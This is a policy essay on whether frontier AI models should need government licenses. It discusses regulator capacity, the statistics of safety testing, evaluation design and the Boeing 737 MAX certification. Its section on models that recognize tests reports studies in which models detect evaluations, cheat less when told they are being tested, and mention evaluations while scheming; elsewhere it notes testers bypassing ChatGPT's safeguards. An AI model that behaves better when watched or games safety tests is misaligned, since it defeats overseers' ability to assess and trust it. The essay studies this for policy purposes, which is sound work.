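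These results are a weak guide to how licensing would affect frontier models. The FDA relaxed its rules for devices that had been in use for years and whose risks it understood, whereas a new frontier model may have abilities that nobody has seen before. The Class II devices still needed clearance, so the larger result measures the effect of loosening a license rather than removing it.

Banking shows how easy it is to overestimate regulation's effect on new entrants. Americans founded an average of more than 130 banks a year from 1976 to 2009, but only four in total from 2010 to 2015, after the financial crisis and the new rules that followed it. In *Where Are All the New Banks?*, Adams and Gramlich (2014) used a statistical model based on interest rates, local incomes, population and other factors to estimate that at least 75% of the decline would have happened without any change in regulation.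 Low interest rates hurt new banks most because they had no income from older loans made at higher rates. Adams and Gramlich could not isolate the effect of the new rules because the economy was weak when they took effect. New banks needed a charter throughout the period, so the study concerns the effect of added rules, not of licensing itself.

Approval can also help a newcomer by giving buyers a reason to trust its product. *Regulatory Approval and Expanded Market Size*, a study of American drug use, found that when the FDA approved an existing drug for a further use, the share of the drug's patients who took it for that purpose rose by 4.1 percentage points, or 40%. A hospital that would hesitate to buy an unknown developer's model might buy it if it were licensed. The study did not compare large firms with small ones, so it doesn't show whether this benefit would make up for the cost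 of licensing.

### When training costs more than compliance

Supporters of licensing can reply that the cost of training already keeps most competitors out. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, put the cost of a frontier system at hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, and count five to ten American firms that build such systems. A $20 million compliance cost would add 2% to the cost of a $1 billion model. Carpenter (2024), in *Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, likewise suggests that development costs alone may leave a few dominant firms. He adds that approval is probably more workable in such an industry, because a regulator can monitor a small number of producers.

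The reply is persuasive about the cost of applying but omits the risk of refusal. If investors see a one-in-ten chance that the authority will refuse to license a $1 billion model, making it worthless, they face an expected loss of $100 million, five times the cost of compliance. The loss would often be smaller, since the developer could add safeguards and apply again. Even so, a company with several models on sale could survive a refusal that would ruin a newcomer.

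The reply works less well for followers, companies that use better algorithms to match older frontier models at much lower cost. If a follower spent $30 million on training and the law covered its model, compliance would raise its costs by two-thirds. Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies that spend more than a set amount on AI research or computing each year, partly because a fixed compute threshold covers more firms as training gets cheaper. Their approach would exempt the follower even if its model were as dangerous as those the license was meant to control. Legislators therefore must choose between leaving some capable models uncovered and imposing heavy costs on some small firms.

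The price of training is irrelevant for open-weight developers because they can't control copies that other people hold, however much they spend. Carpenter notes that cheap techniques for modifying a model make it hard to say which versions count as new products. If every version needed its own license, a company that spent $50,000 adapting a free model could face a compliance cost 400 times as large.

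Academic groups rarely train frontier models, so few would apply for a license. But they would lose access to the weights of powerful models, which they need to retrain the models or examine their internal workings. Howard quotes researchers at Stanford and Princeton who warned that flaws in closed models might go unnoticed until they caused harm. Exempting universities from the license would not help if companies could no longer publish the models that academics study. The authority could require developers to give qualified researchers full access, but if developers decided who qualified, they could turn away their critics.

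## Whether regulators have the skill and resources to judge models

When Calder applies for a license, the authority needs people who can test the model and judge the results. Many critics of licensing doubt that governments have enough of them. Government bodies in the United States (CAISI) and Britain (the AI Security Institute) already test frontier models. Neither can block a model's release, but their budgets, staff and record give a rough idea of what a licensing authority could do.

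In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha and colleagues examine whether disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing are technically and institutionally feasible. Licensing is technically feasible if methods exist for telling dangerous models from safe ones. It is institutionally feasible if a public body has the staff, money and authority to use those methods. Licensing demands more of an institution than disclosure does, because officials must judge every model instead of collecting documents about it. If they can't assess the models properly, the license becomes either a formality or a ban. Hiring more staff can solve only the institutional problem, because some of the necessary tests may not exist yet.

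### What the American and British testers can do now

CAISI received $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The think tank IFP puts CAISI's budget at about $15 million because it includes part of a loan from a federal technology fund. The British AI Security Institute reports annual funding of £66 million (about $88 million).

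CAISI's budget may grow. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, requests $27 million for it in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI will need close to $100 million. IFP estimates that $26 million would pay for a minimal version of the center and $84 million for one that could do everything the administration has asked of it.

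The British institute has more than 100 technical staff. CAISI doesn't publish its own figure, but Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the British institute has more than three times as many people, which suggests that CAISI has around 30. Its staff work in six small teams, none of which was hiring at the end of September 2026, according to NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*. (The administration has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.) Applicants must be US citizens, which rules out many AI researchers.

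CAISI has also lost its leaders. In April 2026, the White House removed the center's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His replacement resigned within months, and the center still had no permanent head in November, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, which would be a substantial loss for such a small group.

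Low pay makes recruitment harder. Most of the technical posts in NIST's request pay about $144,000 or $169,000. The British institute pays staff below the senior leadership up to £145,000, or about $195,000, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Many of its staff turned down offers worth millions from AI companies. Governments can therefore hire some experts who care more about the work than the money, but they may struggle to find 200, especially if candidates have just seen the White House dismiss a director in his first week.

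Both bodies depend on developers for access to closed models. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes voluntary agreements with companies and unclassified evaluations that focus on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The AI Security Institute also tests models before release but has no power to require this. It says it has privileged access to companies' development approaches, but The New York Times reported that its researchers receive no information about how the leading models are trained. The institute has priority use of public computing programs worth more than £1.5 billion. IFP budgets computing for CAISI at 8% of staff and overhead costs, so computing is probably not the main constraint.

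Security clearances matter because some of the knowledge needed to judge a weapons risk is secret. Khan notes that the US government has classified intelligence and weapons expertise that no company can match, but has no workable way to share them with the people who test models. The British institute draws some of its staff from the intelligence agencies, and its interim director came from GCHQ, which handles signals intelligence and cybersecurity.

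In 2026, CAISI published assessments of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. Because GLM-5.2 is open-weight, CAISI could test it without its developer's cooperation. CAISI also tests American models before release, and had agreements to do so with Google, Microsoft and xAI, but less is known about the results of those tests. In June, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. ABC News reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

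The British institute published a study in 2025 that found chatbots could sway people's political opinions. In 2026 it tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has examined. Its testers needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model and obtain hacking advice. It was the only government body outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos Preview, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. The testing may have begun before the announcement, so the review may have taken more than six days.

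According to Transformer, Anthropic's safety documents for Mythos and Fable and OpenAI's for GPT-5.6 list several vulnerabilities found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI's staff may have reported their findings privately, so this doesn't prove that they are less skilled than the institute's. Transformer describes them as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. It says their main weakness is that no company or agency has to listen to them.

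### How many reviewers a license would need

Suppose an authority reviews 30 models a year and each review takes eight people four weeks. Khan counts about five frontier developers in the United States, so this would allow six models a year for each. The reviews would take 960 person-weeks, or 20 full-time staff working 48 weeks a year. They would cost $7 million, using IFP's estimate of $350,000 per technical employee, including overhead.

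The number of reviews depends heavily on what counts as a new model. If every modified version needed its own review and the total rose tenfold to 300, the authority would need 200 people. It could avoid most of that increase by giving small changes a shorter check. If 270 of the 300 reviews took two people one week each, it would need about 31 people.

| Rule | Reviews a year | Person-weeks | Full-time staff | Staff cost |
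|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only new models need review | 30 | 960 | 20 | $7 million |
| Every version needs a full review | 300 | 9,600 | 200 | $70 million |
| New models get a full review, other versions a short one | 300 | 1,500 | 31 | $11 million |

NIST's plans suggest that these figures are too low. It expects CAISI to publish five evaluation reports in 2029 at its current size, or 12 with the extra $16 million and 34 posts. That is about five additional people for each additional report. At the same rate, 30 reports a year would take almost 150 people. This overstates the staff needed for each review, because the new staff would also do research, develop tests and do unpublished work, but a licensing authority would have to do much of that too. IFP expects evaluation suites to last for years, which would make later reviews cheaper, though models may improve too quickly for the suites to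 last that long.

An average also doesn't show busy periods. Twenty people can form only two full review teams at a time, so if four developers applied in the same week, two would wait a month before anyone looked at their models.

These numbers illustrate Khan's point that the gate in OpenAI's blueprint "binds in proportion to CAISI's capacity". With 20 staff and 300 full reviews to do, the authority could finish only 30. The other 270 models would go on sale unreviewed if the authority had to block them by a deadline, but would stay off the market if they needed a license.

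A shortage of people depends mostly on funding and on how legislators define a new model. Even 200 reviewers would cost less than the British institute's annual budget. A shortage of expertise is harder to fix. An authority with 200 employees might have only three who understand how a pathogen spreads and can also tell whether a model's advice would help someone make it more dangerous. The authority could do only as many sound biological reviews as those three could handle, and hiring more generalists would not help. CAISI, by contrast, appears to have strong experts but too few of them.

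### Fees, private evaluators and embedded evaluators

Applicants could pay for their own reviews, as drug companies have paid fees to the FDA since 1992. If 30 applicants shared the $7 million cost, each would pay about $233,000, which is 0.02% of the cost of a $1 billion model, or 0.8% of the cost of a smaller company's $30 million model. Fees would let the authority grow with its workload without waiting for Congress, but it would still need Congress's permission to pay more than normal government salaries.

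An authority funded by application fees would depend on the companies it regulates. If it had only five large applicants, losing one could cost it a fifth of its income, so officials might hesitate to make the process unpleasant. A yearly charge on every developer above the coverage threshold would weaken this incentive, because the authority would collect the same amount whether it approved a model, refused it or took longer to decide.

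Donations carry a similar risk. OpenAI has pledged £5.6 million to the AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The project funds research on making AI behave as intended, not tests of OpenAI's models, but OpenAI is still funding a program at an institute that tests its models. IFP suggests a foundation through which industry and charities could support NIST's work, including CAISI's. The foundation would need rules to keep donors out of decisions about their own products.

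Private evaluators could do the testing instead. They can pay market salaries and hire foreign experts, and several can work at once. CAISI already uses outside help. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that Scale AI published a test of chemistry risks called DualChem in October 2026 through a partnership with the center. Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan's first draft of a federal AI law would have had CAISI license private verifiers, and their FRONTIER Act also requires independent audits. Andrew Freedman of Fathom argues in the Office of Lori Trahan's *What They're Saying* that the technology moves too fast for fixed rules, and that a competitive market of verifiers, accountable for real-world outcomes, could keep up.

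Competition could also push evaluators to be lenient. If Calder chooses and pays its evaluator, a strict one may lose Calder's business to a more lenient rival. Companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them, and many critics blamed this arrangement for the generous ratings that preceded the 2008 financial crisis. An AI evaluator that lost a client would have even fewer others to turn to, since there are only about five frontier developers.

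Letting developers choose their evaluators can weaken a license even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose each evaluator has a 20% chance of missing a serious danger in Calder 4, and their mistakes are independent. If Calder may try three evaluators and submit only a favorable report, its chance of getting one is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. The authority could prevent this by assigning the evaluator, requiring Calder to submit every result and paying evaluators from a common fund. It would still need its own experts to recognize poor work, though fewer staff than if it did the evaluations itself. Khan suggests that, with so few developers to cover, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from nothing.

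Embedded evaluators, like those Amodei has promised to admit to Anthropic, would work inside the companies. They could watch a model through training and internal use, so they would know a good deal about it before its developer applied for a license. Their work could fill the gap in the British institute's knowledge of how companies train their models.

Twenty evaluators split among five developers would mean four at each, too few to cover hacking, biology, chemistry and loss of control in depth. They would also depend on the company for information and daily cooperation, and might come to see its employees as colleagues or future employers. If their access rests on a voluntary promise, the company can withdraw it after an unwelcome report. A law could make the access permanent and have the authority appoint and pay the evaluators. Moving them between companies every year or two would help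 them stay independent, though they would lose some of their knowledge of a developer's systems with each move.

### Whether expertise follows a mandate

Supporters of licensing can reply that agencies usually become competent after legislators give them a job, so today's CAISI is a poor guide to what a licensing authority would become. The FDA is their best-known example. When a medicine poisoned patients in 1937, the American Medical Association's laboratory, not the FDA's, was the first to test it for toxicity. The poisonings led Congress to give the FDA power over new drugs. By the early 1960s, as *Certified Safe* recounts, an FDA medical officer, Frances Kelsey, had refused to approve thalidomide, which later proved to cause birth defects.

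The example supports the reply, but more than 20 years separate the two events, and the FDA already employed inspectors and chemists in 1937. A frontier AI authority would have to learn much faster. More recently, the European Union's AI Office had more than 125 staff in August 2026 and was recruiting about 40 more for enforcement, according to the website veda.ng. This shows that an agency with a mandate can attract staff, but not how well they can judge a model.

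Britain's experience suggests that a regulatory mandate may not be necessary to build expertise. The AI Security Institute built a technical staff of more than 100 in under three years, without the power to license or block anything. It had a large budget, support from successive prime ministers and a clear purpose. CAISI dates from the same year and also has no regulatory power, but it received far less money and, in 2026, lost one leader after another. A mandate could still improve access by requiring developers to hand over information about training that the British institute reportedly does not get.

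Some opponents of licensing also want the government to become better able to evaluate models. Castro's *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety* argues that federal reviews move too slowly for models that take only months to develop, but it also asks Congress to give CAISI more money to evaluate them. The lack of capacity is therefore a strong objection to requiring licenses in the United States immediately, but a weaker one to a law that funds the testers first and requires approval only once they can keep up.

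## Whether anyone can verify the safety a license would certify

A licensing authority with plenty of experts would still have to decide what their tests prove. Castro writes that Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, spoke in 2026 of a possible order that would make "proven safe" the standard for releasing advanced AI systems. Many critics of licensing answer that no test can prove a system safe, so an official who signed a license would be certifying something nobody knows.

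### What a test can prove

Suppose that testers ask Calder 4 to break into a copy of a bank's computer system. If it succeeds and they can repeat the result, they have proved that the model has the ability, and no later failure would change that. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have worded the task badly, allowed too little time or left out a tool the model needed. Evaluators call drawing out a model's abilities "elicitation". A failed attempt shows only what these testers could elicit, and a more skilled team might get further.

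*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) quantifies this asymmetry by calculating how far a test result should shift the odds between two hypotheses, such as that a model can or cannot produce a certain harmful output. If the testing method gives a false alarm once in 100 cases, one reproduced example multiplies by 100 the odds that the model can produce the output. A clean result barely changes the odds, because a model that produces the output very rarely would probably have passed too.

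Clean test results are stronger evidence when the harm is common. Kaur compares a model that gives harmful answers to 1% of prompts with one that does so half as often. Someone who thinks the model being tested is equally likely to be either, and then sees 520 clean answers, should lower the chance that it is the worse one from 50% to about 7%. If the rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, the chance falls only to 44%. If they are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 200,000, it hardly changes.

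Skilled testers can learn more from fewer attempts. If a campaign of attacks would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, then by Kaur's calculation, one failed campaign is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts from an ordinary benchmark designed to detect a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. A campaign that would succeed against 90% of both kinds provides no evidence either way. A licensing authority would need to know these percentages, but it has few models that everyone agrees are dangerous on which to measure them.

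In 2025, several companies' tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so the companies released the models with extra safeguards, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose Calder runs 3,000 independent trials and the model fails in none of them. If its true failure rate were 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. The trials therefore support, at 95% confidence, a failure rate below about 1 in 1,000. When there are no failures, this upper bound is about three divided by the number of trials, so a bound of 1 in a million requires about 3 million trials.

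Whether a bound is low enough depends on how much people use the model and what happens when it fails. The last column of this table assumes 100 million conversations a day.

| Clean trials | Failure rate they support, at 95% confidence | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | Below 1 in 100 | 1 million |
| 3,000 | Below 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 million | Below 1 in 1 million | 100 |
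| 3 billion | Below 1 in 1 billion | One every ten days |

A hundred failures a day would matter little if each were a wrong date in a history essay, but even one may be too many if it gives working advice on making a pathogen more contagious. Kaur assumes a developer could feasibly run at most 100,000 prompts. For harms rarer than about 1 in 70,000, even a test with no failures on all 100,000 would not halve the odds that the model is the riskier of two candidates. Kaur argues that nobody has ruled out catastrophic risks being this rare, without claiming that any particular one is, and advises evaluators to look for other kinds of evidence instead of building larger benchmarks.

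A bound also allows for some mistakes. If the authority licensed every model with 3,000 clean trials, a model that fails once in 1,000 would pass about one time in 20. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), which proposes a statistical certificate for AI regulation, says that lawmakers must explicitly allow for such errors. Its own formula, Hoeffding's inequality, can lead to the opposite mistake. From 3,000 clean trials it gives a bound of about 2.2%, compared with 0.1% from the simpler calculation, so developers might have to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough.

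This arithmetic is valid only if the trials are independent. If Calder's 3,000 prompts are 100 questions in 30 wordings each, and Calder 4 responds the same way to every wording, Calder has effectively run only 100 trials and the bound rises to 3%. The arithmetic also requires failures to occur at random. But a criminal would keep trying until something worked, and the failure rate in ordinary conversations is a poor guide to how long that would take.

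Testers also have to think of a failure before they can look for it. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial remedy, based on a 1953 method for estimating how likely the next animal a naturalist sees is to be a new species. In its simplest form, if 3,000 outputs include 30 kinds of failure that appeared exactly once, the chance that the next output shows a new kind is about 30 in 3,000, or 1%. The paper adapts the method so that a developer can check an upper bound on this chance after every trial and stop once it is low enough. An ordinary confidence calculation would be invalid if the developer used the results to decide when to stop.

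The method gave tighter bounds than the older approach when tested on records of real coding sessions. An authority could use it to certify that new kinds of failure are rare. But the bound covers only how often these failures occur, not how much damage one would do. It also holds only if the testers draw their tasks from real use or know how their tasks differ from it.

### Models that recognize a test

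Most tests differ from real use in ways that a model can detect. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 read records of its own work and judge whether each came from a test. It labeled 5.38% of the records from real ChatGPT conversations as tests, compared with 98.9% to 100% of the records from each of six groups of conventional tests.

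The model gave these judgments because the researchers asked for them, so the judgments show that it could tell tests from real use, but not that it had a test in mind while it worked. However, in tests for scheming (covertly pursuing its own goals), its written reasoning referred to an evaluation in 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% in real use.

Trials can miss misbehavior if a model recognizes that it is being tested. Suppose Calder 4 misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never when it recognizes a test, and it recognizes 99% of tests. Then only about 30 of the 3,000 trials could reveal misbehavior, and the model has a 74% chance of passing all 3,000. If it recognizes every test, no number of trials will reveal the misbehavior.

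Researchers disagree about how often models behave differently when they recognize a test. In November 2026, peralice gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to cheat (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions opened by saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The post calls the work "very tentative", and the comparison uses only one task.

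Hsu and Arnesen (2026), by contrast, found in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* that all six models they studied responded worse to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests than in similar real work. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose did, and the results moved in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. An authority that relied on such tests might refuse to license a model that would behave well in use, a different error from the one critics of licensing usually describe.

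Other studies suggest that the problem is general. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of six models. In all six, it could separate test prompts from real ones, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper also cites an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model's outputs so often mentioned being in a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which ran eight experiments on 37 open models, concludes that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of test recognition they measure. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models, which had shown almost no sign of recognizing tests, came close to American levels within months.

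In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues, a group of more than 100 experts with advisers from over 30 countries and international organizations, found that reliable testing before release had become harder over the previous year, partly because more models could distinguish tests from real use. Dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected. Mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but the group wrote that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviors.

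### Changes after approval

Suppose Calder gets its license for a chatbot in March. In June it lets the model run code and send email. Customers retrain the model for their own work, and in September Calder lets it use ten times as much computing on hard problems. The trained parameters on Calder's servers may be the same as in March, but none of the 3,000 trials tested a model that could send email.

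Retraining can do harm that the original tests would not reveal even if Calder ran them again. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers retrained models to sound warmer. The retrained models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing false beliefs, yet they scored about as well as more reliable models on standard benchmarks.

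The authority could save staff time by giving small changes a shorter check, but only if officials can tell beforehand which changes will have little effect on safety. Giving a model an email account takes an afternoon of programming, yet it may affect safety more than months of further training.

### Why a drug trial can establish more

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that drug-style approval fits frontier AI, partly because the product keeps changing. The FDA can pool the experiences of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. If Calder's customers have retrained the model and connected it to different tools, an incident with one version may be weak evidence of how another will behave.

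Safety is also harder to verify for frontier AI than for drugs because the risks are more uncertain. Drug regulators know most of what can go wrong and where to look for it. Doctors have studied liver damage for decades, for example, and can measure it and estimate how likely it is. With frontier AI, regulators may be able to identify a possible disaster but not estimate its probability, and there may be disasters no one has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming to the stress tests that financial supervisors ran before 2008, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

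They also point out that AI risks can spread, whereas a drug's side effects are usually limited to the people who take it. A pathogen designed with a model's help could infect people who never used the model, and a thief who copied the model could use it in a country with no licensing.

Drug trials do not prove safety either. If none of 3,000 patients suffers liver failure, the trial supports the same bound of 1 in 1,000, and a million later patients could include hundreds of cases. Regulators can accept this risk because the cases would appear one at a time, which would let regulators change the label or withdraw the drug. If a model could help to cause a catastrophe, its first serious failure after release might be that catastrophe. Unlike a drug, a model may also behave differently during testing, and some users may search for ways to make it cause harm.

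Monitoring a product after approval is also hard. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of the drugs the FDA approved in 2008. It found that five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to study those drugs further.

Carpenter and Ezell do not call approval unworkable, and write that nobody should read their analysis as an "impossibility result". Drug approval took most of a century to develop, alongside advances in statistics and pharmacology, and they think better tests and experience with lighter AI rules could make approval more suitable for AI. They also see a weakness in learning from experience, because the worst harms might leave no chance to use what was learned.

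### Asking for less than proof

The arguments so far count heavily against a license that requires proof of safety, but an authority could ask for something Calder can supply, such as a safety case. This is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Calder might concede that its model could help with a pathogen, then argue that a filter blocks dangerous requests and that its staff would spot most of those that got through.

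Testing each safeguard separately takes fewer trials than testing them together. Suppose Calder claims that the filter misses at most 1 in 100 dangerous requests and that monitoring misses at most 1 in 20 of those the filter misses. Together they would let through at most 1 in 2,000. Calder would need about 6,000 trials without a miss to show that directly, but only about 300 for the filter and 60 for the monitoring if it tested them separately, with slightly less confidence in the combined result. This works only if the testers try the monitoring on dangerous requests that have already passed the filter. A request that gets past one safeguard may well get past the other, and monitoring that does well on crude requests may do badly on these.

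*Certified Safe* proposes a scheme that resembles a safety case. It acknowledges that two of the main obstacles are writing a complete list of requirements and finding reliable experiments to test them, and it urges agencies and companies to improve their testing methods well before anyone relies on them for approval. A safety case doesn't remove the uncertainty, but it requires Calder to state which claims the release depends on, so a reviewer can challenge the weakest.

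The authority could also compare Calder 4 with models already on sale. Williams and colleagues tested a way to do this. They removed the last reply from about 1.3 million real ChatGPT conversations and had the next model write new ones. GPT-5.2 classified only 5.12% of the simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real ones.

The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparable cases where a type of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release. OpenAI's usual tests, which use deliberately difficult prompts, got seven right. But the simulation's estimates for GPT-5.4 were no better on average than assuming the previous model's rates would continue. One kind of misbehavior, in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search, was 21 times as common as predicted.

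Comparison is least useful for the dangers that matter most in licensing. Williams and colleagues note that a simulation of 1 million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million, and that old conversations can't show how a model will use new tools. A relative standard can also loosen over time. If each model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, the seventh successor could be nearly twice as risky as the original, so the authority would have to compare every model with the same baseline.

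A license could instead focus on safeguards. No tester can show that a safeguard will always hold, and an authority that required such proof would have refused every leading model that the British AI Security Institute has examined. But it could require that the safeguards withstand, say, 500 hours of attack by a team with stated skills and access. The license would then certify only what the team did and how long it tried.

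### Who should bear the burden of proof

Critics who say that nobody can verify a model's safety usually assume that the model should go on sale anyway. Supporters of licensing can reply that if the authority can't tell whether Calder 4 is safe, Calder can't either, and that by selling it Calder exposes people to a risk they never agreed to. The limits of testing would then be a reason to hold the model back.

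A rough calculation shows why testing alone can't settle whether to release a model. Suppose that releasing Calder 4 would bring benefits worth $10 billion and that a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. On average, release is worthwhile only if the chance that the model ever causes a catastrophe is below about 1 in 1,000. If clean tests hardly change people's estimates of that chance, someone who starts at 1 in 100 will still refuse afterward, and someone who starts at 1 in 100,000 will still release. The outcome then depends on the law's default, which is to prohibit release under a licensing requirement and to allow it under a blocking power.

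Supporters of the license have to assume that the chance of catastrophe is not tiny to begin with. They also have to assume that a refusal would prevent the harm, even though a foreign rival might release a similar model or Calder might keep using its own in-house. And they have to name evidence that would be enough for approval. Otherwise the license bans every model above the threshold, and Howard's objection to demanding guarantees applies. Carpenter and Ezell, citing the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, add that being able to imagine a horrific outcome does not by itself justify the most restrictive response.

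Opponents who take catastrophe seriously have to assume that most new models will be safe enough, and that people will notice and correct a bad release in time. Experience supports these assumptions less than it may seem to. If developers had released 100 frontier models without a catastrophe, the rule of three would support only the conclusion that the risk from each was below 3%, and that limit is thirty times the break-even figure in the example. Applying it to the next model also means assuming that model is no more dangerous than the last hundred, although it will probably be more capable than any of them.

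A legislature could divide the burden of proof. The government would have to show that a model has a dangerous ability, which testers can prove, and the developer would then have to show that its safeguards are good enough. Many companies' voluntary safety policies already work roughly this way, requiring stricter safeguards once a model crosses a set level of capability. The public would still bear the risk of any dangerous ability that testers failed to find.

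## How approval could give false assurance and weaken liability

If testers miss a dangerous ability and the authority licenses Calder 4, the license could make matters worse. Hospitals, insurers and Calder's own engineers might take fewer precautions because they believe a government-approved model is safe. If the law allows it, Calder might also use the approval in court to defeat claims from people the model has injured.

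### How people respond to approval

No government has licensed a frontier model, so the evidence about how people respond to approval comes from other products. Approval does change what people use. After the FDA approved existing drugs for further purposes, a larger share of patients took them for those purposes. Doctors may be right to trust a drug more once the FDA has examined it, so this isn't evidence of carelessness. Companies may also become less diligent once they have approval. Drug makers have been slow to finish the follow-up studies they promised the FDA, although they might never have promised them without the FDA.

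A useful license would do more harm than good only if it made people much less careful. Suppose the authority's review prevents 40% of dangerous releases. If people then take fewer precautions and each remaining dangerous release does 50% more harm, total harm still falls by 10%. Total harm would increase only if the harm from each remaining release rose by more than two-thirds.

### The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX

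Critics of licensing can point to the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017 and which crashed twice within two years of entering service. Its new software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle at which air met the wings. According to a staff report for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), false readings from this sensor triggered MCAS in both crashes. The first killed 189 people in Indonesia in October 2018, and the second killed 157 in Ethiopia in March 2019. The report said that two such crashes of a "compliant airplane" proved the regulatory system fundamentally flawed.

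Some of the failures came from the certification process itself. The FAA certified the MAX by amending the 737's original 1967 certificate, so reviewers concentrated on the parts Boeing had changed and the parts those changes affected. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found that this approach worked for separate changes but did not adequately cover their combined effect, their interactions or their effect on the crew. MCAS became much more aggressive during the five-year process, but some certification documents did not reflect this. Boeing also assumed that pilots would immediately correct any strong force on the controls, but the crews of the two flights did not respond as it expected.

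Other failures came from delegation. The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. It initially judged that Boeing could handle 35 of the MAX's 93 certification plans, or 38%. By 2016, Boeing had 87% of the certification work, according to Fierce Sensors' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*. The FAA at first kept the review of MCAS for itself, but late in the process it let Boeing give final approval, Insurance Journal (2020) reported.

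The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to independently assess Boeing's plans for certifying it. It said a staff shortage may have left too few FAA specialists on the project, and some of the agency's engineers had little experience with key parts of the design. It also received reports of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA. The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, found that Boeing's arrangements did not make these employees independent enough.

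Delegation explains only part of what went wrong. The FAA kept responsibility for the flight controls for several years, and its own rules did not require anyone to test MCAS for a mechanical failure combined with a human error. The Joint Authorities Technical Review wrote that even extensive delegation does not compromise safety if the regulator supervises it properly. When the FAA recertified the MAX in 2020, it judged for itself whether the design changes complied with its rules, according to HSToday. But Senate Commerce Committee staff found that, during the recertification, Boeing inappropriately influenced simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure.

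An AI authority could make both kinds of mistake. A shorter check for small model changes would save staff time, but it would resemble the amended certificate. Reviewers might approve Calder 4's access to email in June and its use of extra computing in September without testing the two together. Private evaluators whom Calder chooses and pays would be in much the same position as the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

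The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020) is more favorable, judging the certification system effective. The experts the committee consulted said that requiring an entirely new certificate would not have made the MAX safer. The committee described its approach as collaborative, not investigatory, so it may not have pressed Boeing and the FAA as hard as the other inquiries did. Still, deaths on American air carriers fell from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in fiscal year 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. Better technology, training and procedures contributed to the decline, but with that record it is hard to argue that certification generally makes aviation careless.

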